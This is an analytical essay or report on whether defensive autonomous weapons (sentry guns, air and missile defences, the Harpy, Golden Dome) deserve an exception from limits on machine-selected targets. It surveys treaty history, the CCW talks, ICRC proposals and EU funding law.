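| Mine that a soldier sets off by hand | Yes | Yes | Not covered by the Ottawa ban |
| Sentry gun with an operator | Yes | Yes | In use |
| Anti-personnel mine | No | Yes | Banned by 162 states |
| Sentry gun in automatic mode | No | Yes | No confirmed use |

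Governments have held back only from weapons that select people as targets and fire without human approval. So the chief condition behind the exception seems to be that the machine selects no person as its target, which is close to Jones's reason for exempting missile defence. This condition is easy to overlook because defensive weapons usually meet it. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* observes that older sensor-triggered weapons have mostly been defensive, but have often also been fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to a narrow type of target.

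One could object that states banned mines for being crude and long-lasting, and that a machine able to distinguish between targets would be different. This objection has some merit. The Super aEgis II's buyers feared mistakes and are not reported to have objected in principle to a machine killing a person, so better sensors might have satisfied them. But then the condition that matters is reliable identification, and guarding a fence does not make a gun better at identifying people.

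Velez-Green, by contrast, accepts the sentry gun. He thinks a gun that can fire without permission would make war in Korea less likely, because North Korea would see less chance of breaking through. The demilitarized zone is 250 kilometres long and Seoul is 35 miles to the south, so waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. He would limit defensive robots to stationary, short-range guns, which an army can't use for conquest.

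That is a better line between attack and defence than the 2015 letter drew, since an inspector can measure a gun's range and see whether it moves. It also partly addresses the worry about accidental war. But a short-range, stationary gun still endangers anyone within its range, and Velez-Green relies on keeping innocent people out of that range, rather than on the gun being defensive, to protect them.

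### Whether a marked zone makes it fair

Suppose an army clears a strip of land, fences it and puts up signs in every local language. Loudspeakers warn anyone who comes near. A person who climbs the fence anyway has made a choice, and the army may reasonably treat that choice as hostile. The machine can then rely on the person's location and no longer needs to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

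Velez-Green thinks Korea's demilitarized zone meets this standard. He describes it as a heavily fortified strip where no civilians live, and most North Korean refugees leave through China, so he considers it reasonable to presume that anyone inside is a combatant. Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 on the same assumption. Velez-Green concedes that the presumption would fail on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat. SIPRI reports that some lawyers also consider automatic fire lawful in such a zone if civilians are unlikely to be there and the force is proportionate.

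The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has added that soldiers already choose targets by place. In "reconnaissance by fire", they shoot into a position to find out whether an enemy is there. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that a soldier who does this still understands what it means to kill someone, even without knowing who is there. This is a version of the dignity objection, which a fence does not answer. A marked zone is more likely to answer the objection about identification. To test whether it does, one can consider the people most likely to enter the zone by mistake or out of need.

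The Turkish army laid mines on grazing land near a village, and nine-year-old Erkan Erol was wounded when he and other children went in to gather their sheep. Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006) reports that the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held Turkey responsible. According to a summary on the legal site Lexploria, the court called the army's two rows of barbed wire "clearly insufficient to prevent children crossing".

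Ten years later the court decided a similar case the other way. Erkan Sarıhan, a 12-year-old shepherd, was badly hurt in 2003 by a mine in a field with barbed wire, warning signs and a watch post. The village mayor had regularly passed on warnings to the inhabitants. According to Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, the two soldiers on watch could not see the whole field and did not notice him. The court found no violation of his right to life, in a judgment the blog calls "astonishingly laconic". Hürriyet Daily News' *Euro Court finds Turkey rightful in mine zone incident* reports that a military inquiry had blamed his parents for not telling him about the mines.

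The ruling may be right about what Turkey owed the boy, but it does not make his entry a fair ground for force, since he was herding sheep and threatened nobody. His case also shows a problem with even well-marked zones. Warnings keep out the people who understand and heed them, so those who still enter will include attackers, young children and people too desperate to turn back. In peacetime, there may be no attackers among them.

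A sentry gun could be better than a mine at sparing civilians, because its operator might see on the screen that the person approaching is a boy with sheep. That advantage disappears if the gun fires by itself at any human shape.

East Germany lined its border with mines and automatic-fire devices, and its leaders called the Berlin Wall an "anti-fascist protection rampart". After reunification, German courts convicted three of those leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to escape. The men argued before the European Court of Human Rights, in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany*, that most states restrict access to their borders and let guards shoot at people who ignore warnings. This is essentially the marked-zone argument. The German government replied that the victims were "unarmed fugitives who were not a threat to anyone", and in 2001 the court found the convictions compatible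 with the European Convention on Human Rights.

In 1984 Sir Vincent Evans, a British member of the UN Human Rights Committee, said that using automatic weapons along frontiers to kill someone for crossing was "simply a summary execution, without trial". He argued that crossing, even illegally, could never be one of the most serious crimes, the only crimes for which international law allowed the death penalty.

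South Korea's border defences differ in purpose from East Germany's, because South Korea fears an invasion while East Germany was imprisoning its own people. But a gun that recognises only human shapes can't tell an escape from an attack. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A gun programmed to treat everyone in the zone as an enemy would have classed him as a target.

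People can make the same presumption. According to a court record on lagen.nu, in March 2009 Turkish soldiers used thermal cameras to watch a large group crossing a prohibited border zone. They assumed the group were terrorists and fired warning shots with anti-aircraft machine guns. Investigators later found traces of mortar fire and footprints in the snow, but no bodies. An operator who sees only a distant patch of heat may have little more information than the machine.

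**A surrendering soldier.** The law of war forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. A mine cannot respond to surrender. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms. It could also issue spoken warnings, so in principle it could have told people how to be spared. Heller, quoted by Schwarz and Renic, thinks recognising surrender involves "little more than object recognition".

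That may be true of an uninjured man who hears the order and stands still with his hands up. It is less likely to be true of one crawling with a broken arm or carrying a wounded friend. Soldiers also misread such people, and an enemy may fake surrender to get closer. But a soldier who is unsure can wait and shout again, while an automatic gun will do so only if its programmers anticipated the case and set it to hold fire.

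The marked-zone reply is therefore most convincing during an invasion, when an army has evacuated the strip and large numbers of armed soldiers are crossing it. It is much weaker for a gun or minefield that stands ready through years of peace, as most border defences do.

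## Defensive weapons that support an attack

Unlike the fixed sentry guns that Velez-Green would permit, most air-defence weapons travel on trucks, tanks or ships, so a commander can bring them on an attack or order their crews to start one.

How easily a weapon changes roles depends on what has to change. If engineers must rebuild it, other governments may notice and have months to respond. If it only needs new software, they are much less likely to notice. If it only needs new orders from the commander, the change can take an afternoon.

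### The Harpy

The Harpy is a small propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead, searches for air-defence radars and dives into them. Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon. According to SIPRI, Israeli forces had used decoys and radar-homing missiles very successfully against air defences in that war.

The crew launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship and gives it an area to search. They don't need to know where the radars are. When it arrives, the Harpy searches for radar signals and follows programmed rules about which kind of radar to attack first. If it can't find that kind, it searches for the next kind in the programmed order. No person approves the target. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". An upgraded version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours.

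IAI also advertises the Harpy on its website as "creating a safe corridor inside enemy airspace". The Harpy protects the pilots who fly through that corridor by destroying radars that could guide missiles towards them, but for the people living below, the attack begins when the first Harpy hits a radar guarding their city.

In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn, who criticised the loose use of "defending" in the American directive, considers radar-hunting weapons primarily offensive. SIPRI also calls them offensive, but accepts that they can carry out defensive missions. In the invented war, country A's invading army would probably bring radars ashore to keep B's aircraft away, and B could release Harpies over its own beaches to destroy those radars. If B later wanted to bomb A's ports, it could send Harpies ahead of the bombers, and the Harpy crews would only have to enter a different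 search area.

B's Harpies would be defensive over the beach only in the sense that B was resisting an invasion. In both places they search for a target that isn't flying at anyone. A government can therefore classify the Harpy consistently if it defines "defensive" by position and target, but has to reconsider before every launch if it defines the term by mission.

The Harop, a later relative of the Harpy, also has a camera and a mode in which an operator can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including air-defence systems and a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in control. SIPRI's impression was that users reserved the fully autonomous mode for radars. That makes technical sense, because the weapon can find a military radar by its signal, which a bus does not emit.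 But the signal does not show who is standing beside the radar. It may not even show whose radar it is, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the S-300 air-defence system.

Armed forces were slow to adopt weapons like the Harpy. Scharre wrote in Just Security that many countries had built automatic protection for vehicles, but only one weapon then in use searched a wide area and attacked by itself. Germany, Britain and the United States cancelled similar projects, partly for technical and cost reasons and partly because letting a weapon choose its targets was controversial. That reluctance may be fading. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

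### Anti-aircraft missiles in other roles

Ukraine has used Patriot both to guard cities and to ambush aircraft. In 2024 Colonel Rosanna Clemente, an American air-defence officer, described how Ukrainian crews had driven Patriots close to the front and attacked a Russian A-50, a large radar plane that helps direct other aircraft. The crews needed new orders and a new position for this role.

The ambush was defensive in that Ukraine was resisting an invasion, and the launcher waited for its target to come within range, as a defensive weapon does. But the launcher had moved away from whatever it normally protected. The A-50 carried no bombs, but it was helping others attack. Under the American directive, such a mission would hardly count as local defence against a time-critical or saturation attack, so a Patriot meant to fire automatically in ambushes would probably need senior review.

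Russia has fired S-300 anti-aircraft missiles at Ukrainian cities since 2022. They are inaccurate against targets on the ground, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had added satellite navigation to some of them. Other anti-aircraft missiles have needed little change to attack ships. In April 1988, American warships fired Standard anti-aircraft missiles at an Iranian missile boat. In a 2016 test, the US Navy sank an old frigate with a newer Standard missile, the SM-6, which engineers had adapted largely through software. South Korea, by contrast, had to rebuild the American Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile to produce its first ballistic missile.

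| Weapon | Defensive use | Use in an attack | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Stops missiles aimed at its ship | Does the same while the ship shells a coast | Nothing about the gun |
| Harpy | Destroys an invader's radars on home soil | Clears a path for bombers | Orders, including the search area |
| Patriot | Guards a city | Ambushes aircraft near the front | Orders and location |
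| SM-6 | Shoots down aircraft and missiles | Sinks ships | Mostly software |
| S-300 | Shoots down aircraft and missiles | Hits cities | Orders, and reportedly some added equipment |
| Nike Hercules | Shoots down aircraft | Becomes a ballistic missile | Hardware |

Defensive missiles that can also hit ships and cities are less of a problem for the defensive exception than they seem. When a crew fires an S-300 at a city, a person has chosen the target by entering its coordinates, so the crew needs no exception for autonomy. A government could allow automatic fire at incoming missiles and still require a person to select every ground target, even if the same launcher is used for both. The Harpy is harder to regulate this way because it chooses its own targets on every mission.

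### Protection for an advancing army

Some defensive weapons help an attack just by working as intended. Kallenborn points out that defence in a single engagement can support an offensive war by protecting the invaders from the defenders' fire. The launcher on A's warship did this in the hypothetical invasion. A tank's automatic interceptor does it too, because a crew protected from anti-tank missiles can drive into streets it would otherwise avoid.

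Egypt used defensive weapons to support an attack on a large scale in October 1973, when its troops crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli forces in the occupied Sinai. Anti-aircraft missiles, many of them on the Egyptian bank, kept Israeli aircraft away from the crossing. The missiles were defensive in position and design, and they targeted aircraft on their way to bomb Egyptian soldiers. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the attack would have been impossible without them. Whether the war itself was offensive is disputed, since Egypt was trying to recover its own territory.

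Whether a defensive weapon is supporting an attack matters for some objections to autonomous weapons but not for others. A tank's interceptor is no worse at recognising a missile when the tank is advancing, and destroying a missile violates nobody's dignity in either case. Someone concerned mainly with target recognition and dignity can therefore accept the interceptor on an invader's tank. People who fear that autonomy will make wars more likely have more reason to object, because better protection makes attacking less risky.

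### Jervis and the security dilemma

A government that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbours, who then arm themselves. All of them may end up less safe, even if nobody wanted a war. This is the security dilemma, and Jervis's article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the best-known account of when it is severe.

Jervis argued that the two most important factors are whether attacking is easier than defending and whether governments can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Together, these factors produce four situations.

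| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | The most dangerous case: everyone arms for attack, and striking first pays | Arming still alarms the neighbours, but each side can be fairly safe with modest forces |
| **Governments can tell them apart** | A peaceful state can show its intentions, and an aggressor's purchases give warning | The safest case: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

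If Jervis is right, an exception for defensive weapons could save sailors and also reassure other states. A state that automated only its defences would show its neighbours that it did not intend to attack, provided they could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis suggested that a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of your country but can't help you enter theirs, and a fixed fortress comes close to meeting that test.

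The usual criticism is that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who had worked on disarmament at the League of Nations, joked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had used the idea of an offensive or defensive advantage in so many inconsistent ways that it explained little. Jervis quoted Madariaga's joke and used the Egyptian missiles to show that even anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack. He still thought some distinctions were possible, and that a weapon could favour attack or defence without being useless for the other.

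Autonomy doesn't inherently favor attackers or defenders. Kallenborn suggests that it may help defenders, who know the ground and can set it up to confuse an attacker's machines. But autonomy may make governments more willing to start wars, because they can send machines instead of soldiers.

### Why the superpowers limited a shield

The security dilemma is most acute with defences against nuclear missiles. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit them. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral. Five years later the Soviet Union agreed to limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the United States.

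Each country relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A missile shield could undermine that ability because it works much better against a weakened enemy. Suppose B has 2,000 nuclear warheads, and A has 200 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting its target. If B launches all its warheads in a first strike, A's interceptors stop about 160 and the other 1,840 get through, so the shield hardly helps.

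Now suppose that A strikes first and destroys 95% of B's warheads, and B retaliates with the remaining 100. A can fire two interceptors at each. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of the time, and about four warheads will get through. Four nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, but B's leaders might fear that A would accept the risk. They could build more missiles. They could also plan to launch at the first sign of an attack, before A could destroy their missiles, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

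The treaty therefore banned each country from defending its whole territory. It let each side protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. Defending silos was less alarming than defending cities, because it helped a country's missiles survive to retaliate without protecting its population from the other side's retaliation. The treaty also prohibited interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

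Many of the treaty's limits applied to things that the other side could observe. New early-warning radars, for instance, had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and American satellites found it. Soviet officials first said it was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

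The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, mainly to defend itself against countries such as North Korea, which might have only a few missiles. That is a reasonable aim, and a small shield can't stop thousands of Russian warheads. Still, in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The director of the next American shield later said that some of these weapons were designed to penetrate American defences, and cited them as a reason for building it.

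### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a US missile shield directed by General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, in the White House's *The Iron Dome for America*, to protect the country against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The order required the Pentagon's plan to include weapons in space that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The plan also had to include ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch", but the order does not specify how. If the Pentagon did this by bombing missiles on the ground, it would be attacking first in the name of defence.

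Guetlein's first public account of his priorities was more modest. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that he said on 17 September that the programme would give priority to stopping attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the nation's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, connects existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, relies on newer technology such as lasers. By the logic of the 1972 treaty, protecting leaders may even be stabilising, because an enemy can't hope to prevent retaliation by killing the people who would order it. Guetlein told the Senate in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026) that the shield would ensure the nation "can fight back". A rival that accepted this aim could still fear the interceptors in orbit.

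*Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a vast constellation of those interceptors that does not yet exist. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of components, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein puts the programme's cost at about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that fully carried out Trump's order.

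Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026) reported in August that work could stop in October unless Congress continued funding it. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that an extra $18 billion Trump had requested was unlikely to come. The Golden Dome team's deputy director said in AFCEA's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* that the team had nevertheless completed two live-fire exercises in eight months.

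### Who would decide to fire

Officials have said little about what people would do in Golden Dome's firing chain, and what they have said has been changing. In March 2025, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (Defense News, 2025) reported that the US Army planned to define its operators' tasks at each control station before adding more AI. That August, Defense One (2025) reported that officials at a conference would not explain what AI-enabled fire control meant in practice. A contractor there described people supervising the system instead of running it. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further, arguing that Golden Dome's timelines require decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

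Guetlein gave the clearest official answer on 14 September 2026. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes him as saying that in peacetime Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop", and reports that he expects to automate more of it as the threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they ask who decides that the threat has sped up, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the move to more automation.

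The peacetime setting is also hard to reconcile with the programme's first priority. A surprise attack on the nation's leaders would probably begin in peacetime, when people still had to approve each shot. They would have to decide very quickly or have switched to automation before they knew an attack was coming.

Interceptors in orbit leave even less time. The engines of a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burn for roughly three minutes. If satellites take 45 seconds to confirm a launch and an interceptor needs two minutes to arrive, a person has about 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches, with no time for a person to approve each shot. They recommend agreeing on firing rules in advance and rehearsing them, as Israel does with the rules that let radar detections trigger air-raid warnings automatically. However,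 a mistaken interception would destroy another country's rocket, which is a more serious error than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

Emil Michael considers automatic fire in space low-risk. That is plausible for a warhead already falling towards Chicago, but less certain for a rocket that took off a minute ago, which might be carrying a satellite or, a few times a year, astronauts. Governments usually announce such launches, so a mistake is unlikely in quiet times. An unannounced launch during a crisis, with the system set to automatic, would be much more dangerous.

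An interceptor in orbit also regularly passes over other countries, far from the people it protects, and it may be able to hit satellites as well as missiles. On the day of Guetlein's remarks, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the United States already has space control weapons in orbit, which he described as "capable of defending the joint force against hostile adversary action". Russian or Chinese officers would have to rely on his description of how the United States intended to use them.

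### What rules about use can fix

Supporters of the defensive exception can reply that the distinction between defence and attack holds even though some cases are hard to classify. A Phalanx firing at a missile is clearly different from a drone hunting soldiers, and the dozens of countries with automatic defences for ships, bases and vehicles have mostly bought weapons of the first kind.

A rule can also govern how a force uses a weapon, regardless of what the weapon can do. Armed forces already work this way. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although its manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. A policy could likewise allow a Patriot to fire automatically at ballistic missiles but forbid it to do so in an ambush.

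A rule about how weapons are used can cover the S-300 and the SM-6, because a crew can follow one rule for incoming missiles and another for cities and ships. It can also cover the Patriot ambush. It restricts the Harpy if it forbids autonomous weapons to search for targets, but not if it allows anything "defending" friendly aircraft. It can keep the tank's interceptor from firing at people, but it can't stop the tank from advancing.

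However, rules about how weapons are used are harder to enforce between enemies. An inspector can count launchers and measure a radar, but a commander can change an order after the inspector leaves. A navy can discipline its own officers for leaving a gun in automatic mode, but it cannot discipline another country's officers and may never find out which mode their guns were in.

The reply works least well for a national missile shield. A's interceptors destroy missiles flying towards A, whether A is the victim of a nuclear attack or has just launched one. No rule about when the interceptors may fire can permit the first use and prevent the second, unless A is willing to leave its cities undefended after it attacks. That is why the negotiators of 1972 limited the number and location of each side's interceptors.

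## How treaty proposals, funding law and an AI company treat defence

Diplomats who spent three years drafting international rules for autonomous weapons decided against classifying the weapons by purpose, though some governments asked them to exclude air defence from the rules. The European Union did use the word "defensive" in a law on research funding. Missile defence became the test case in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

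### The CCW text and its limits

A group of government experts met under the CCW from 2024 to 2026 to draft provisions that states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, does not contain the word "defensive". It covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, whatever the weapon protects.

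Two clauses prevent a navy from arguing that its anti-missile gun falls outside the text. Under the first, a weapon is still autonomous if a person has set the parameters of its targets, as a Phalanx crew does when it adjusts the target speed limits. Under the second, a weapon still counts as lethal if someone uses it only to destroy objects, such as missiles. But a third clause allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, and air defence would be an obvious candidate.

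The draft sets limits on use instead of an exemption. Under it, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build it to destroy or disable itself. They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The table applies the main limits to two weapons from earlier cases.

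| Limit | Phalanx switched on during a missile attack at sea | Patriot in automatic mode over Iraq in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast objects heading for the ship | Missiles, but friendly jets could match the criteria |
| Duration | Minutes | Long periods with no enemy missile in the air |
| Area | About two kilometres around the ship | Airspace full of friendly flights |
| Number of engagements | 21 seconds' worth of ammunition | As many as the loaded launchers allowed |
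| Deactivation | Possible between bursts, hardly during one | Possible, but crews had little time and trusted the computers |

Both weapons were protecting people from what looked like incoming missiles, so a rule based only on whether a weapon was defensive would have treated them alike. The limits show why one was much more dangerous to bystanders. But the draft gives no figures for any of these limits and mostly describes what states "should" do, so an army could decide for itself that, for example, a month counts as a short time.

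The group adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The report still affirms that weapons need human control and judgement, but the group cut the references to predictability and reliability, which matter a great deal for air defence. Even if a commander limits how long a battery operates and the area it covers, the battery can still shoot down a friendly jet if its computers misclassify the jet as a missile.

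*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats also removed a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. This deletion is harder to regret. The provision would have been a useful safeguard against drones that hunt soldiers, but taken literally it would also have forbidden the automatic mode of every close-in gun, since nobody can review a missile that is two seconds from the ship. A rule that strict needs an exception, and the negotiators had not written one.

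### How states with air defences argued

On the last day, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put its understanding of the definition on record. According to the machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what the weapon can do and "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed". He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

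He also explained that a weapon's users have chosen its targets themselves if they picked out a particular formation, but not if they named a class of objects and left the weapon to choose among them. The Pentagon made nearly the same distinction in 2023. A gun set to fire at anything fast, low and inbound is therefore autonomous under both texts.

Earlier that week, by contrast, Czechia's delegate had raised a concern that the definition might automatically cover "defensive systems operating under strict time constraints" (session transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The delegate gave air and missile defences and systems that protect vehicles as examples, and pointed out that these weapons respond to incoming objects and protect civilians as well as troops.

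This resembles the American exemption, with its conditions about time, targets and the people protected, but the effect would have been much larger. Under the American exemption, a weapon skips one senior review but still goes through the ordinary checks. If a treaty's definition left out air defences altogether, its limits on area and duration would not apply to them, and a battery like the ones in Iraq would be exempt from rules that might have made it safer.

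Czechia's delegate made a better argument by asking the group to consider what people do in a particular operation as well as how engineers built the weapon. A crew that identifies one missile at the horizon and then lets the gun shoot it down has chosen the target, while a crew that leaves the gun on all day has not. This distinction is sensible, and it would apply equally well to a weapon used in an attack.

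Türkiye accepted the text, but its delegate put on record the country's interpretation that one of the provisions on human control did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection covers far more than shooting down missiles, and could even include Kallenborn's robot dog firing its cannon at a tank formation.

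India proposed defining autonomous weapons by what they are "designed to" do instead of what they can do. Ireland objected that this would create a loophole, and the history of sentry guns suggests that Ireland was right. A manufacturer could claim to have designed a gun for use with an operator, even if the gun had an unadvertised automatic mode.

### The decision of November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations, so the decision was left to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were voting members of the CCW, more than half its membership. But the CCW decides by consensus, and Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate for a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that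 existing law was enough.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

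The experts therefore have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

States also haven't settled whether to exempt defence. Czechia, or any other state that relies on air defences, can withhold its agreement until the text protects them, and a state that finds such a clause too broad can do the same. The most likely result is probably more general language about control that each government can interpret for its own weapons.

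### What the Red Cross would allow

The ICRC wants a treaty that sets firmer limits based on the target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the group's nearly finished draft.

The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording nearly identical to that of the treaty against anti-personnel mines. It would also ban any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings, such as a human shape or an aircraft's speed and height.

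The second addition would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves. The ICRC lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers would not qualify. It is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it.

A ship's gun firing at a missile passes both tests easily. The gun's radar matches speed and course, not a human shape, and a missile is the first item on the ICRC's list. The captain would still have to observe limits on time, area and surroundings. None of these rules would depend on whether the ship was taking part in an invasion.

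A battery firing at a crewed bomber is harder to judge, because the ICRC does not discuss crewed aircraft in its paper. On the more natural reading, the ban covers weapons that search for people, not weapons that search for the machines people travel in. One could argue that a bomber's profile represents the people inside, since a bomber always has a crew, but the tanks and warships on the ICRC's own list have crews too. The bomber is also military by nature, so on that reading the battery may fire at it automatically and kill everyone aboard.

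The battery is more likely to break the second rule, because a profile that an airliner can match does not restrict the weapon to military objectives. It might comply in airspace that civilian aircraft had left, if its criteria were narrow enough. It could not have complied over the Persian Gulf in 1988 if Flight 655 met its criteria.

| Weapon firing automatically | Defensive by position and target? | Under the two Red Cross proposals |
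|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, at a missile | Yes | Allowed, within limits |
| Missile battery, at a bomber | Yes | Probably allowed, if its criteria exclude airliners |
| Ship's gun, at a civilian speedboat full of explosives | Yes | Not allowed, because the boat is military only by use |
| Sentry gun, at a soldier storming a border post | Yes | Banned |
| Harpy, searching for military radars | No | Allowed, within limits |

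The last two rows show that the ICRC draws a different line from the 2015 letter. It would forbid a stationary gun behind a fence but allow a drone that flies into another country to look for radars. That makes sense for someone who worries mainly about shooting the wrong people or about machines choosing whom to kill. Anyone who worries mainly about an arms race or accidental war will find it too permissive, because states could still build large numbers of drones that hunt tanks and warships.

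The rule could endanger a defender attacked by speedboat. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors aboard the American destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden. Under the ICRC's proposals, a person would have to decide to fire at such a boat. That requirement is reasonable despite the risk to the defender, because a gun that fired by itself at every boat approaching a ship in harbour would mostly kill fishermen and harbour workers.

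A commercial drone carrying a grenade is a harder case for the ICRC's proposal. If the drone is military only by use, the proposal would not allow a laser to shoot it down automatically, even though it has nobody aboard and may be seconds from a barracks. Lawyers could reply that someone has permanently turned the drone into a weapon, which makes it military by nature. But the radar may not be able to distinguish it from an identical drone filming a wedding.

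### When a person can check the target

The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, and the ICRC holds that people, not machines, must make the legal judgements. An autonomous weapon picks its target after someone has switched it on, so the ICRC concludes that its users must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful.

Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that nobody can complete that check in advance, because the duty is to verify the particular object that the weapon is about to hit. An officer switching the weapon on may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but cannot yet check whether the vehicle that later appears in front of the sensor is a launcher.

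Similarly, a captain who puts a ship's gun in automatic mode can't verify an object that comes over the horizon twenty minutes later. Unless an officer looks at the object then, only the gun's radar and computer will check it. Sari accepts that machines may do part of the checking, provided their users can predict how they will do it and account for the result afterwards. The group of experts cut these requirements, predictability and traceability, from its report a few days after Sari's article appeared.

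Sari describes three ways to handle the checks that must come after activation. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, but current technology cannot do this for some questions. Or its programmers can make it hold fire whenever a shot would raise a question it cannot answer. Sari considers the third option the least technically demanding, though it makes the weapon less useful.

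Here it matters whether the weapon is defending something. A Harpy that holds fire because it can't classify a radar loses a target and can go on searching, but if a ship's gun holds fire because it can't classify an object, sailors may die. Defenders therefore have a stronger reason than attackers to let a weapon fire at something it can't classify. But defence doesn't make such a shot any less dangerous to people inside the target, such as the two men in the Tornado.

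### The European funding rule

The European Defence Fund pays for companies and researchers to develop military technology together. The European Union set it up for 2021 to 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021). According to *The European Defence Fund*, by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, the regulation was the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

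Article 10(6) of the regulation, which Article 36 (2024) quotes in full, denies money for developing lethal autonomous weapons that carry out "strikes against humans" without "the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they choose and when they engage them. The Fund may still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

The first part restricts less than it seems to. It requires only that human control be possible, so a sentry gun with a manual mode might qualify even if its buyers meant to leave it in automatic. It also covers only strikes against humans, so the Fund could pay for a gun that shoots down missiles, or a drone that attacks empty trucks, even if there were no exception for defence.

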